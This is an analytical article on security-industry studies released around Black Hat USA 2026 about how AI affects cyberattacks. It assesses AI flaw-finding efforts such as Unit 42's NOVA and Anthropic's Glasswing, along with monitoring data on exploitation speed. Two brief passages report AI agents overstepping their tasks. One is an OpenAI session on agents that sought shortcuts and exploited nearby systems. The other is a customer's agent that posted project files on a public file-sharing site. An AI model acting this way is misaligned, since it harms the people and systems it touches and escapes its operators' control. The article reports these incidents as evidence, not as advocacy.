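# AI and familiar cyberattacks: the studies released around Black Hat USA 2026

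## The August 2026 reports and the terms needed to read them

Black Hat USA is a computer-security conference held every summer in Las Vegas. Around the 2026 conference, in the first week of August, security companies released reports on how attackers break into organisations and how artificial intelligence (AI) has changed that. The trade site Virtualization Review covered ten of them in its *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026), published on 5 August. The roundup concludes that AI makes attacks faster and more numerous, but that the attacks are still of familiar kinds: phishing (messages that trick a person into giving up access or running something harmful), stolen passwords, services left open to the internet, misconfigured systems and tampered software components.

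The two conclusions need different evidence. The claim that AI makes attacks faster is causal, so researchers have to compare attacks that use AI with attacks that don't to support it. Counting the methods found in the records can support the conclusion that they are the old ones, as long as the people counting would have noticed something new.

THE Journal republished almost the same text on 17 August as *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). Both articles interpret the studies the same way, but the strength of the claim varies from sentence to sentence. In THE Journal's headline, the studies "suggest" that AI accelerates attacks, while in its opening line they demonstrate it. The closing section in Virtualization Review puts the claim more cautiously, limiting the effect to the volume and pace of "some activities".

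The ten releases come from six companies, each with its own data and way of counting. Palo Alto Networks published four through its research team, Unit 42. Cisco's Talos team wrote two, and BeyondTrust, CrowdStrike, Dataminr and Trustmi published one each. The roundup's editors generalised across them, sometimes loosely. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) says that AI agents (language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal without being told each one) set off warning signs at 2.5 times the rate people do, which the roundup describes as a 2.5-fold increase. The roundup attributes "the bulk" of the losses in Dataminr's report to ransomware, but Millares (2026), in *Dataminr*, gives 25%. The roundup also says that one AI-assisted campaign never fully compromised its targets, although Unit 42 reported "confirmed impact" from the part the attacker did by hand.

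The roundup departs further from its source on phishing, which it calls "more prevalent than AI-specific intrusion methods" in the cases that Cisco investigated last quarter. Cisco Talos (2026) made no such comparison. Its review of those cases does not mention AI, and it would count a phishing message written by a chatbot simply as phishing.

Earlier reports had reached the same conclusion. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, wrote that 2025 brought a general acceleration rather than a wave of entirely new techniques. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a similar finding from Google, whose researchers saw attackers adding AI to the established phases of their work.

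### Black Hat and the reports timed to it

Black Hat began in 1997. The 2026 event ran from 1 to 6 August at the Mandalay Bay resort. It had four days of training courses, a day of summits, and two days of research talks, tool demonstrations and a trade-show floor called the Business Hall. Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* put attendance at more than 20,000.

A review board of security specialists selects Black Hat's research talks, called Briefings, from submitted proposals. The board does not rerun experiments, so acceptance is much weaker evidence than replication, but it does mean that someone outside the speaker's company has asked what is new and how the speaker knows it.

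Company reports don't go through that step. The company decides what to count, when to publish and which reporter to tell first. Cisco Talos shared its study of attackers' AI logs exclusively with Axios, which covered it in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Dataminr (2026) described its report as "released just ahead of the show". SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that CrowdStrike timed the previous edition of its report to the 2025 conference in the same way.

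The roundup consists of releases of this kind. It leaves out the session that the advisory firm Forrester (2026) called the most discussed of the week. In that session, OpenAI staff described experimental AI agents that got stuck on hard tasks, looked for shortcuts and ended up exploiting nearby systems.

Forrester's analysts wrote that "AI and freshly funded marketing budgets crowded out familiar, practical risks" at the event, including those involving critical infrastructure, connected devices, browsers and phones. Human risk "barely registered", even though Talos had found phishing in more than half of its recent cases days before the conference opened. In SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026), the guest columnist Jason English described million-dollar booths for startups selling AI agents to security teams, and thought the past year had disproved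 the idea that automation replaces experts. In WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), Tony Anscombe, who works for the antivirus company ESET, complained of a "vast array of presentations" that blamed AI for one threat or another. He objected that people still set the AI's tasks.

These are impressions, and Forrester and ESET also have things to sell. Still, reports about AI and speed do well in a week like that. The conclusion that old methods persist went against the mood of the event, which makes it slightly more credible.

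### From first access to extortion

Attackers usually begin an intrusion by scouting which company, systems and employees to target. Google Cloud describes AI's role at this stage as a "high speed research assistant", which can save an attacker hours of reading.

The next stage is initial access, the way the attacker first gets into the victim's systems. Attackers can use phishing, a stolen password, or a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw. Researchers often publish a proof of concept, a small working demonstration that the flaw can be triggered, and attackers adapt it. A zero-day is a flaw that someone finds or uses before a fix exists.

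Patching time is how long an organisation takes to install a fix once it is available, though reports start and end the measurement at different points. The 43-day median that circulated in August comes from Verizon and, as Hive Security (2026) describes it, covers the full patching of flaws that attackers are already known to exploit.

AI can save attackers time on most of these routes by drafting phishing messages, searching code for flaws and helping turn a published proof of concept into a working exploit. It helps least when an attacker buys a valid password.

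Once attackers are inside a network, their activity can look very ordinary. In April 2026 Cisco Talos investigated an attack by a group that uses the Sinobi ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. The attackers installed a modified copy of a legitimate remote-management tool, which made their traffic resemble an administrator's. They used an account with a weak password to move between machines, prepared data for theft, and encrypted computers across the whole network about three days after getting in.

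Breakout time is the time between an attacker's first foothold and their first move to another machine. The average for 2025 was 29 minutes, according to Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026). Because it is measured from when the attacker is already in, it is not directly comparable to patching time. Some thefts have no breakout time because the attacker doesn't need a second machine. CrowdStrike observed one such group go from taking over an account to stealing data from online services in under five minutes.

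Inside the network, AI mostly saves the attacker some programming. CrowdStrike most often saw attackers use it to generate commands or payloads (the code an attacker wants to run on the victim's machine), especially small utility commands after getting in. Its analysts judged that this lets less skilled attackers produce fairly robust scripts.

An AI agent can carry out several of these steps in sequence. How well it does so depends a good deal on its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026), which describes Unit 42's own flaw-finding system, reports that a single model without a harness produces too much noise and misses whole classes of flaws. The separate term "AI-enabled malware" covers malicious software that its makers wrote with AI or that calls on AI while it runs. Some counts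 also include ordinary malware that merely carries an AI brand name.

Outsiders learn about intrusions mainly from telemetry and incident response case files. Telemetry is the data that a security company's products send back from its customers' machines and networks. Incident response is the work of investigating and ending a break-in. Both kinds of record describe the victim's side, so they usually contain no trace of whether the attacker used a chatbot.

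### What the ten releases count

Several of the August figures sound like measurements of attacks and are something else. BeyondTrust, which sells tools for controlling logins and privileges, announced that 75% of investigations involved identity or privilege. Headlines followed, such as the one on Lagonsin (2026), in *BeyondTrust warns identity risks drive most attacks*. But the investigations were research projects that BeyondTrust's own lab had chosen to pursue, as the details in Security Buzz's *Research Finds Most Attacks Exploit Identity Trust, Not Bugs* make clear. (A figure from real incidents does exist: Sophos (2026) traced 67% of last year's cases to identity.)

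Unit 42 examined 4 million automated malware analyses to see how samples contact their operators. The results describe network traffic, regardless of who wrote the malware. Trustmi gave its highest sophistication grade to about two-thirds of the payment frauds it analysed. SecurityInfoWatch (2026) reported that the grade reflects how convincing the fraud was, not how often AI was involved.

| Publisher and subject | Kind of data | Period, or date of release | Does it measure attackers' use of AI? |
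|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks: search for flaws, via Zou | Output of the company's own AI system | Two months; released 4 August 2026 | No, only the defenders' |
| Palo Alto Networks: Unit 42 on malware traffic | Automated malware analyses | Released by 5 August 2026 | No |
| Palo Alto Networks: Unit 42 on an AI-assisted campaign | One attacker's files and chat logs | Released 30 July 2026 | Yes, for one operation |
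| Palo Alto Networks: XCSSET, malware for Macs, via Virtualization Review | Dissection of one malware family | Released by 5 August 2026 | No |
| BeyondTrust: research index, via Security Buzz | The lab's own research projects | The lab's first year, from 2025 | No |
| CrowdStrike: threat hunting | Customer telemetry and investigations | July 2025 to June 2026 | In part |
| Dataminr: mid-year report, via Millares | Public sources, plus other companies' figures | First half of 2026 | By example |
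| Cisco Talos: attackers' AI logs | Prompt logs and project files | Released 4 August 2026 | Yes |
| Cisco Talos: incident response | Case files | Second quarter of 2026 | No |
| Trustmi: payment fraud, via SecurityInfoWatch | Fraud attempts it observed | First half of 2026 against first half of 2025 | Not as a rate |

Only two of the ten reports are wholly about attackers' use of AI, and both rely on data that was exposed by mistake. Talos studied files that hackers had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios. IT Brew reported that Unit 42 could read the logs of the campaign it studied because the attacker's agent had opened its own home directory to outsiders. More careful attackers may work differently.

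The other releases have a simpler limitation, since a security company mostly sees attacks on its own customers. A firm that gains customers will count more attacks even if attackers change nothing, so the rise in Trustmi's count from 119 attempts in half a year to 597 may partly reflect a larger customer base. Results also vary with the sample. Phishing ranked first among Talos's cases, while the exploitation of vulnerabilities ranked first in Verizon's breach data. *CVSS Is Telling You the Wrong Thing* (Miller-Osborn, 2026), written by a Dataminr officer, cites the Verizon result. It also credits Dataminr's patching figure to Verizon and its breakout figure to CrowdStrike, so the breakout time that the roundup lists under Dataminr is not a second measurement.

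Publishers also choose their own categories and sometimes change them. CrowdStrike used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard. This year it added automated attacks and reported growth of about 4%, after 27% the year before. The two rates are hard to compare, though 4% does not fit well with the idea that AI is multiplying attacks. CrowdStrike also says in its method note that some of its statistics cover only part of the year.

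CrowdStrike and Talos also classify the activity they see using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques from the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK classifies a malicious script the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, so nearly any AI-assisted attack will look familiar, and some of the apparent continuity may come from the classification. CrowdStrike partly avoids this problem by also using ATLAS, a MITRE catalogue for attacks that use or target AI.

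Zou's study leads into an advertisement for a new patching service, and Miller-Osborn's post promotes a tool for ranking vulnerabilities. An interest in selling something influences which counts a company publishes, though it doesn't make those counts wrong. A company selling a faster defence has a strong reason to publish counts about speed.

None of the ten releases has a comparison group that would show how quickly similar attackers breach similar targets with and without AI. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for the claim about speed. A change in a figure over a year may reflect AI, but it may equally reflect better criminal tools, more stolen passwords or a change in who was monitoring the attacks. CrowdStrike acknowledges this problem with one of its own speed measures. Its analysts write that attackers now often exploit a vulnerability within two days of a public proof of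 concept, but that this pattern "predates the widespread integration of frontier AI into vulnerability research".

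## An automated search for flaws in 3,915 open-source projects

For one of the August releases, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 spent two months running an AI system called NOVA (Network and Open-Source Vulnerability Analyzer) on 3,915 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Zou reports 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities, nearly all of them new. This study is the closest in the group to an experiment, although it involves no attackers or victims. It bears on how quickly AI can find flaws, and finding flaws is only one part of an attack.

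### How NOVA works

NOVA divides the work among many AI agents. A scoping agent picks a project and a plan for searching it. Discovery agents, running on several models, then read the code in parallel. They work out how the program is built, where outside input comes in, and which operations could do damage, such as opening a file or running a command. They also check whether any path leads from that input to one of those operations. The harness logs the paths that the agents have examined or ruled out, and the agents produce a ranked list of suspected flaws.

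Suppose a web application lets customers download invoices by file name. A discovery agent might trace the name from the customer's request to the operation that opens the file and find no check in between. A customer might then be able to download a file from another folder. So far this is only a suspicion, since the check may be elsewhere in the code.

Other agents write a proof of concept for the strongest candidates, and verification agents replay it in a clean, isolated copy of the program. In the invoice example, the replay succeeds if the program returns the forbidden file. Further agents act as hostile reviewers and look for reasons to reject the finding. "Gatekeeper" agents then score it and decide whether to publish it, archive it or send the project back for another round. For the findings that survive, NOVA drafts a patch and writes a report for the project's maintainers, the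 people who look after its code, often as volunteers.

Zou uses "confirmed" to mean, essentially, that a replay succeeded. This helps screen out the nonexistent flaws that language models sometimes describe, because replaying one won't return the forbidden file. But it doesn't show whether real users set the program up that way, or whether outsiders can get such input to the vulnerable code. FuzzingBrain, a smaller AI-assisted search for flaws, has explicit rules to guard against these problems. A test must enter the program at the correct point and must not cross a security boundary artificially. NOVA's hostile reviewers may apply similar rules, but Zou doesn't list their rules or give an error rate.

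People are involved only in a "final review", and it is unclear how many findings got one. NOVA produced about 230 findings a day, so checking each thoroughly would have taken a large team.

The figure of 14,090 is the number of flaws that passed Palo Alto Networks' own tests. The maintainers' verdict would be better evidence, but Zou names none of the affected projects and doesn't say how many findings their maintainers have accepted or fixed. Palo Alto Networks is reporting the flaws with the help of two clearinghouses, Lightwell and Akrites. The Linux Foundation launched Akrites with Amazon, Google, Anthropic and other companies to give critical open-source software a single process for disclosing and fixing flaws. A later edition of the study renames a product but doesn't change the results, and no later count seems to be public.

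### What the total contains

About 2% of the projects account for 57% of NOVA's findings. The system found 6,117 flaws, or 1.6 per project, in the 3,833 projects written in Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, many of which are small packages that other programs build on. It found 7,973, or 97 per project, in the other 82, which include many large web platforms and servers. The 17 of those written in PHP average 161 each. Zou gives no figures for individual projects, so a few very flawed programs could be raising these averages.

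The number of distinct flaws is also unclear. Zou counts 5,421 "supply-chain findings". Of these, 1,280 are flaws in packages that other software depends on. The other 4,141 are "downstream exposures", meaning an application can reach a flawed package through its own code. An exposure matters to whoever runs the application, but repairing the package would usually remove it. If the 14,090 include the exposures, the number of distinct flaws drops to 9,949.

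Zou doesn't say whether the total of 14,090 includes the 5,421 exposures. The exposures would fit within the 6,117 findings for Go and JavaScript, which suggests that they are part of the total. But NOVA produced a working proof of concept from the downstream application for only 2,776 of them. If the total includes the other 1,365, it includes findings that don't meet the study's own standard of confirmation. Separate counts therefore look slightly more likely, though "14,090 findings" is a safer description than "14,090 flaws".

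Unit 42 also checked the findings against public records and found 85 matches. Others had published most of those two to eight weeks after NOVA found them. Zou infers that many organisations are now running such searches and that attackers probably are too. The matches suggest that someone else is looking, but they make up only 0.6% of the total, and public records omit flaws that people have reported privately or that attackers keep for themselves.

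### Severity and the scoring system

According to Zou's summary, 40% of the findings are rated high or critical. The ratings come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard method that gives each flaw a score up to 10, based on fixed questions about how an attacker would reach the flaw and what damage would result. High starts at 7 and critical at 9.

Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-123633 Portfolio Status* (2026) gives a severity score of 9.2, which is critical, to a flaw in NGINX, a widely used web server. An attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by a victim, and can automate the attack. A successful attack could expose the product's data, let the attacker change it, and make the product unavailable. The score would be higher if the attack were easier to carry out or if the harm extended beyond the affected product.

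The number of NOVA's findings rated high or critical depends on the version of CVSS used to score them. It is 5,600 (39.7%) under version 4.0 and 4,030 (28.6%) under the older version 3.1. Zou reports both figures, but the summary includes only the higher one.

Version 4.0 doesn't always give the higher score. Intruder's *CVE-2026-0257* (2026) lists a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software at 9.1 under version 3.1 and 7.8 under version 4.0. The two assessments differ on where the harm falls, with version 4.0 placing most of it on systems beyond the firewall.

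Some maintainers don't use the scores. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the data-transfer program curl, which runs on billions of devices, writes that the project's members "basically don't believe in CVSS scoring" and only sort flaws into four severity levels. The scores also describe only how bad an attack would be, so attackers may never exploit a flaw that scores 9.

### Comparison with fuzzing

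Automated searches for flaws are much older than language models. The established method is fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed input until it crashes. Fuzzing is good at finding memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it.

Only 557 of NOVA's findings (4.0%) were memory or calculation errors. Adding flaws that let an attacker exhaust a program's resources brings the total to 1,121, or 8.0%. Many of the rest were logic errors that cause no crash, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to see a page or running a visitor's input as if it were code.

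Zou is broadly right that earlier automation didn't cover this 92%, but the share also depends on which projects Unit 42 chose. Memory errors occur mainly in C and C++ programs, and only 39 of the 3,915 projects are in that group. The PHP and Java programs contain few such errors for any tool to find. Unit 42 didn't run a fuzzer on the same programs, which it would have needed to do to show what AI adds.

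An attacker who used one of NOVA's findings would get in through a type of flaw that defenders have dealt with for decades, such as a missing permission check or a badly handled file name. This is only weak evidence that AI-era attacks remain familiar, because Unit 42's list of flaw types could hide something new, just as ATT&CK can.

FuzzingBrain's developers, who came fourth in a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, combine AI with fuzzing by using a language model to write the small test programs that a fuzzer needs. By February 2026 they had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. That total is far smaller than NOVA's, but the projects' own maintainers had confirmed 43 of the flaws and fixed 36.

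### The 14-project model comparison

Unit 42 ran one controlled comparison, in which several models searched the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed flaws, 185 of which no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. The models' findings overlapped more on small packages than on large applications.

Zou concludes that defenders need several models. The result also suggests that NOVA has probably missed a great many flaws in these projects. When two proofreaders mark mostly different errors on the same page, the page probably has more errors that neither caught.

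The low overlap could have other causes, though. Language models behave partly at random, so the same model might return quite different lists on two runs, and Zou reports no repeat runs to measure this. False findings would also reduce the overlap, since two models are more likely to report the same real flaw than the same false one. Zou doesn't name the models, which makes the test hard for anyone else to repeat.

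### Project Glasswing and the share of findings that hold up

Zou compares NOVA with OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects that Google launched in 2016. By August 2023, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects. NOVA passed that number in two months, but the OSS-Fuzz figure is for flaws that projects have repaired.

Project Glasswing gives a better idea of what may happen to NOVA's findings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started the project in April 2026. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was holding back from general release, to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only this open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own flaws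 without announcing them.

Anthropic (2026) reports that its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, which is 94.2% of those reviewed and 16% of all candidates. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and responded to 3,635. They had fixed 629 flaws, which is 12% of the reports and less than 2% of the candidates.

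The 94.2% figure is encouraging for AI searches in general, including NOVA, but it doesn't apply to the other candidates, because Anthropic sends the firms the findings that look most severe first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also defines "real" broadly, to include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The firms did not review 3,225 of the 5,087 reports before they were sent.

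Severity ratings were less reliable. In Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and that severe. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Nobody has published a similar check for NOVA. If reviewers confirmed its severe findings at the same rate as Mythos Preview's in May, about 3,500 of the 5,600 would be both real and severe.

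| Search | Period | Findings | Who confirmed them | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, via Zou | 2016 to August 2023 | More than 10,000 in 1,000 projects | The projects, by fixing them | More than 10,000 |
| FuzzingBrain | October 2025 to February 2026 | 62 in 26 projects | Maintainers: 43 | 36 |
| NOVA, via Zou | Two months, published August 2026 | 14,090 in 3,915 projects | NOVA's own tests | No count |
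| Anthropic's open-source search | November 2025 to November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | Outside firms: 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | 629 |

Critics of Glasswing cite a lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and calls the result "a staggering failure". According to Cornelißen, the counts differ because the 217 are the ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix.

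VulnCheck also argues that fixing has almost stopped, citing 15 new fixes in the ledger between early September and early November. But Anthropic's broader count of fixes rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, so fixing continues, though much more slowly than discovery.

In another argument, VulnCheck misreads the word "duplicate" in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic uses it for a finding that turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck attributes the rise in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 in those two months to slow reporting, which gives other people time to find the same flaws first. Duplicates matter for NOVA's count too, since they made up more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger and Zou doesn't explain how Unit 42 removed them from the 14,090.

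Reports that haven't led to a fix may still be correct. In May Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public and some fix flaws without announcing it. Many of the November reports were probably recent, as the ledger had more than doubled since September. Schneier nevertheless found the small number of patches suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding details.

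Results from companies that repair their own software are harder to dismiss, because these companies have no reason to fix flaws that aren't real. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. This is also the closest thing here to a before-and-after comparison, but it compares two models rather than AI with people, and the models were used on different versions of the browser.

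### The load on maintainers

If flaws are now easy to find, the main limit is the time people have to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. Severe flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

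The best public record of handling so many security reports comes from curl. *The pressure* (Willison, 2026) quotes Stenberg's account from May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending nearly every working day on them. Handling each report involves checking the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, finding out when the bug entered the code and drafting a public explanation.

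NOVA averaged 97 findings per project in its group of 82. A team the size of curl's would receive about three months' worth of reports at once.

Early complaints about AI reports were mostly about invented flaws, but now the problem is more often that a report is accurate and still not worth much. Stenberg, in *ignore the slop*, calls the reports "typically accurate and correct", if wordy, yet curl decides that many of them don't describe vulnerabilities. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, the project had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Stenberg had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The other nine had no verdict yet.

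Stenberg's count seems at odds with the 94.2%. Some of the difference may come from Anthropic's new scanning service, launched in October, which sends reports directly to projects that sign up, with no human review. Curl may also be a hard case because so many people have already searched it for flaws. And a maintainer can agree that a program misbehaves as described but deny that this helps an attacker. A replay like NOVA's can't determine whether it does, so maintainers will probably say the same about some of the 14,090 findings.

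Curl also shows that a program can still have flaws after one search. In May, Stenberg announced that Mythos Preview had found one real vulnerability in curl. According to AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, the announcement set off a wave of further research that ended with a release fixing 18 vulnerabilities, then a record for the project. Other searchers found flaws that Mythos Preview had missed, which is consistent with the 14-project test.

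When many organisations scan the same popular programs, maintainers also get several reports of the same flaw. Wheeler (2026) quotes a warning from Akrites that a library may receive five differently worded reports of one vulnerability in a week. A shared clearinghouse should reduce this duplication. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that curl has instead required people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly since 26 October, with only serious ones kept private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the serious levels.

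### From finding flaws to attacking with them

Zou uses NOVA's results to claim that "the patch window has collapsed," but the study has no data on attacks to support this. NOVA shows that a well-funded security company can find flaws and demonstrate them in a laboratory. An attacker has to get the exploit to work on machines that someone else has configured and may be monitoring, find victims who run the affected version, and then profit from the access. The 2,776 exposures that NOVA triggered through a real application come closest to real attacks, but they were still laboratory tests.

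Attackers could benefit anyway. Nearly every model Unit 42 tested found real vulnerabilities, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring their use. Attackers also avoid most of the work that slows defenders down, because one good flaw may be enough and they don't have to report the other 14,089, agree on their severity or write patches. Criminals have already developed at least one zero-day with AI.

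Published fixes also help attackers, because a patch shows where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy argues AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, which makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret while a fix is under way. If he is right, the fixes that result from mass discovery by defenders protect users who install them promptly but make it easier to attack everyone else.

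VulnCheck has identified 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as flaws that Anthropic found, and it knows of attackers exploiting two of them. One was in Ghost, a publishing platform, and let outsiders read the database without logging in. The low number is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks. But exploitation should be rarest when defenders find the flaws first, as they did here, and VulnCheck can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. The number is weak evidence about how often attackers exploit flaws they find themselves.

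Rising numbers of published flaws also don't show who benefits. Epoch AI, a research group, studied a spike in severe vulnerabilities reported by 21 large software makers and other established organisations. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the increase, but doesn't rule out other causes. The increase may mean that attackers have more flaws to exploit, or that defenders are working through a backlog of existing ones.

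In the study, Palo Alto Networks advertises a patching service it introduced the same day, a firewall feature called Advanced Virtual Patching (later renamed Frontier Virtual Patching). A virtual patch blocks attacks on a flawed program as they cross the network, without changing the program. Security companies usually write these patches after a flaw becomes public. According to Fierce Network's *Palo Alto*, the new product is meant to deliver them earlier, using flaws that NOVA finds or that software makers disclose to the company in advance. The company offers protection within hours and says an ordinary patch takes an average of 55 days to install.

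The idea is sensible, especially for factory equipment and medical devices that are hard to update. It also means the company's paying customers can get protection from a flaw while everyone else who runs the same free software waits for its maintainers to work through the reports.

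## Monitoring data on how fast attackers move and defenders patch

Unit 42's search with NOVA involved no attackers, so evidence that attacks have become faster has to come from companies that monitor real attacks. For this, the roundup relies mainly on CrowdStrike's report on the year to June 2026 and Dataminr's report on the first half of 2026. Only a few of their figures measure speed. Breakout time, the one with the longest history, was already falling before criminals had much AI to use.

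### Whose AI agents set off the leads

CrowdStrike collects data on about 7 trillion events a day, such as a program starting or someone logging in. Automated systems pick out about 14 million a day that may deserve a closer look, which CrowdStrike calls detection leads. Over the year the company sent its customers about 36,000 notifications, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Even though one notification can cover many leads, a single lead is very weak evidence of an attack.

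The 2.5-to-1 ratio of AI agents to people is a ratio of these leads. CrowdStrike reported it in a passage about attackers' use of AI and didn't say whose agents they were, so readers could easily assume they were the attackers'.

The agents appear to belong mostly to CrowdStrike's customers. CrowdStrike's *AIDR*, a white paper promoting a product that monitors AI agents, gives the same ratio for "monitored endpoints", meaning the customers' machines. Its example is a company's own agent that was asked to share project files with colleagues and, without having been hacked, put them on a public file-sharing site. A blog version from 15 July, CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), names Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and OpenClaw as examples of the agents that now run on these machines. In a post about the Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) attributes the extra signals to "widespread AI adoption" and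 adds that hunters now find it harder to tell malicious activity from normal AI behaviour.

Some of the leads may still come from agents that attackers control or have hijacked. CrowdStrike hasn't published what share do, so nobody outside the company can use the 2.5 figure to measure attacks.

The figure means that if people set off 100 leads in some period, agents set off 250. It isn't a growth rate either, although the roundup treated it as one. The press release from CrowdStrike (2026) has a different version, in which agent leads "grew at 2.5x the rate" of human ones. That would be true if agent leads had risen by 50% and human leads by 20%, whatever the totals were. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) dates the ratio to the first quarter of 2026 alone. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) took it as a sign of AI's growing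 role in threat hunting, which is the defenders' work. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's intelligence and hunting teams, gives the plainest reading. In CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike*, he says the number gives a sense of how often people use AI, and that "it's being used everywhere".

### Exploits within hours of a proof of concept

Between January and June 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw of flaws with a public proof of concept took place within 48 hours of the proof of concept's release. This is the company's main figure on the speed of exploitation, and it covers only those flaws.

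CrowdStrike doesn't specify whether it counted attacks or flaws. A newly published exploit usually sets off a rush of attempts, so if each attempt was counted separately, a few heavily attacked flaws could account for most of the 88%. The figure is good evidence that attackers are fast, but CrowdStrike gives no figure for earlier years to show whether they have become faster.

One of the report's two case studies concerns CopyFail, a flaw in Linux that lets someone who already has limited access to a machine take full control of it. A researcher published an exploit on 29 April 2026. About 94% of the events CrowdStrike detected in the first 24 hours appeared to be people testing the public code. It is unclear whether such tests count towards the 88%. A group that CrowdStrike links to Belarus used the exploit against a Ukrainian government body just over 20 hours after the flaw became public.

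That group had changed the formatting of the researcher's exploit, probably to get past security software, but not what it did. AI could not have saved the group much time, since the researcher had already done the hard part. AI may have helped earlier, since CrowdStrike writes that researchers "allegedly" used it to find CopyFail. If so, the attackers benefited from AI without using it themselves.

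The roundup's finding that Chinese groups exploit vulnerabilities within 24 hours comes from the other case, React2Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software for building websites. The flaw became public on 3 December 2025, together with patches. Within 24 hours, several working proofs of concept were circulating and two groups that CrowdStrike links to China had attacked. Over the next few days, CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims.

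In the roundup and CrowdStrike's press release, the 24 hours start at the proof of concept, and the claim covers vulnerabilities in general. In the report, the 24 hours start at public disclosure, and the evidence is this one flaw. CrowdStrike says the groups are fast because they watch for new disclosures, quickly check which flaws they can use, and have their tools ready. It doesn't mention AI in this explanation.

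The report is inconsistent on AI's role. In the introduction, CrowdStrike writes that frontier AI "is collapsing the window" between discovery and exploitation. In the chapter with the evidence, it treats fast exploitation as older than frontier AI and only predicts that frontier AI will shorten the time further. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) gives the second, more careful version. CyberScoop reported that 88% of vulnerabilities "were weaponized through AI within 48 hours", which goes well beyond what the report supports.

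### Hijacked AI accounts, infected packages and cloud crime

In May 2026, an attacker obtained a login to a company's cloud account, where the company could rent access to language models. According to the report, the attacker sent the models nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes (the roundup gives "more than 200,000"). The requests came at over 1,600 a second until the service began to limit them.

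CrowdStrike thinks most of the requests came from the attacker's customers, because the requests varied in length and went to many different models. The attacker was apparently reselling the stolen access and leaving the victim with the bill, a practice CrowdStrike calls LLMjacking. The attacker stole access to AI, but ordinary software can forward requests at this rate.

LLMjacking resembles an older crime in which attackers mine cryptocurrency on a victim's cloud account. In one mining case from January 2026, the attacker's wallet had collected about $41,000. Thieves have also learned that AI access is worth taking. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, which covers 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers left cloud credentials in a public code repository as bait. Someone used them to try to reach a Claude model in seven regions of the world.

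Automation also allowed a criminal group to compromise more than 300 software dependencies (packages of code that other programs build on) in one day. The group's malware steals a developer's publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of other packages, which infect more developers. No person has to direct each step, and CrowdStrike doesn't attribute any of it to AI. Self-copying programs are decades old, and a similar one infected 690 packages in November 2025.

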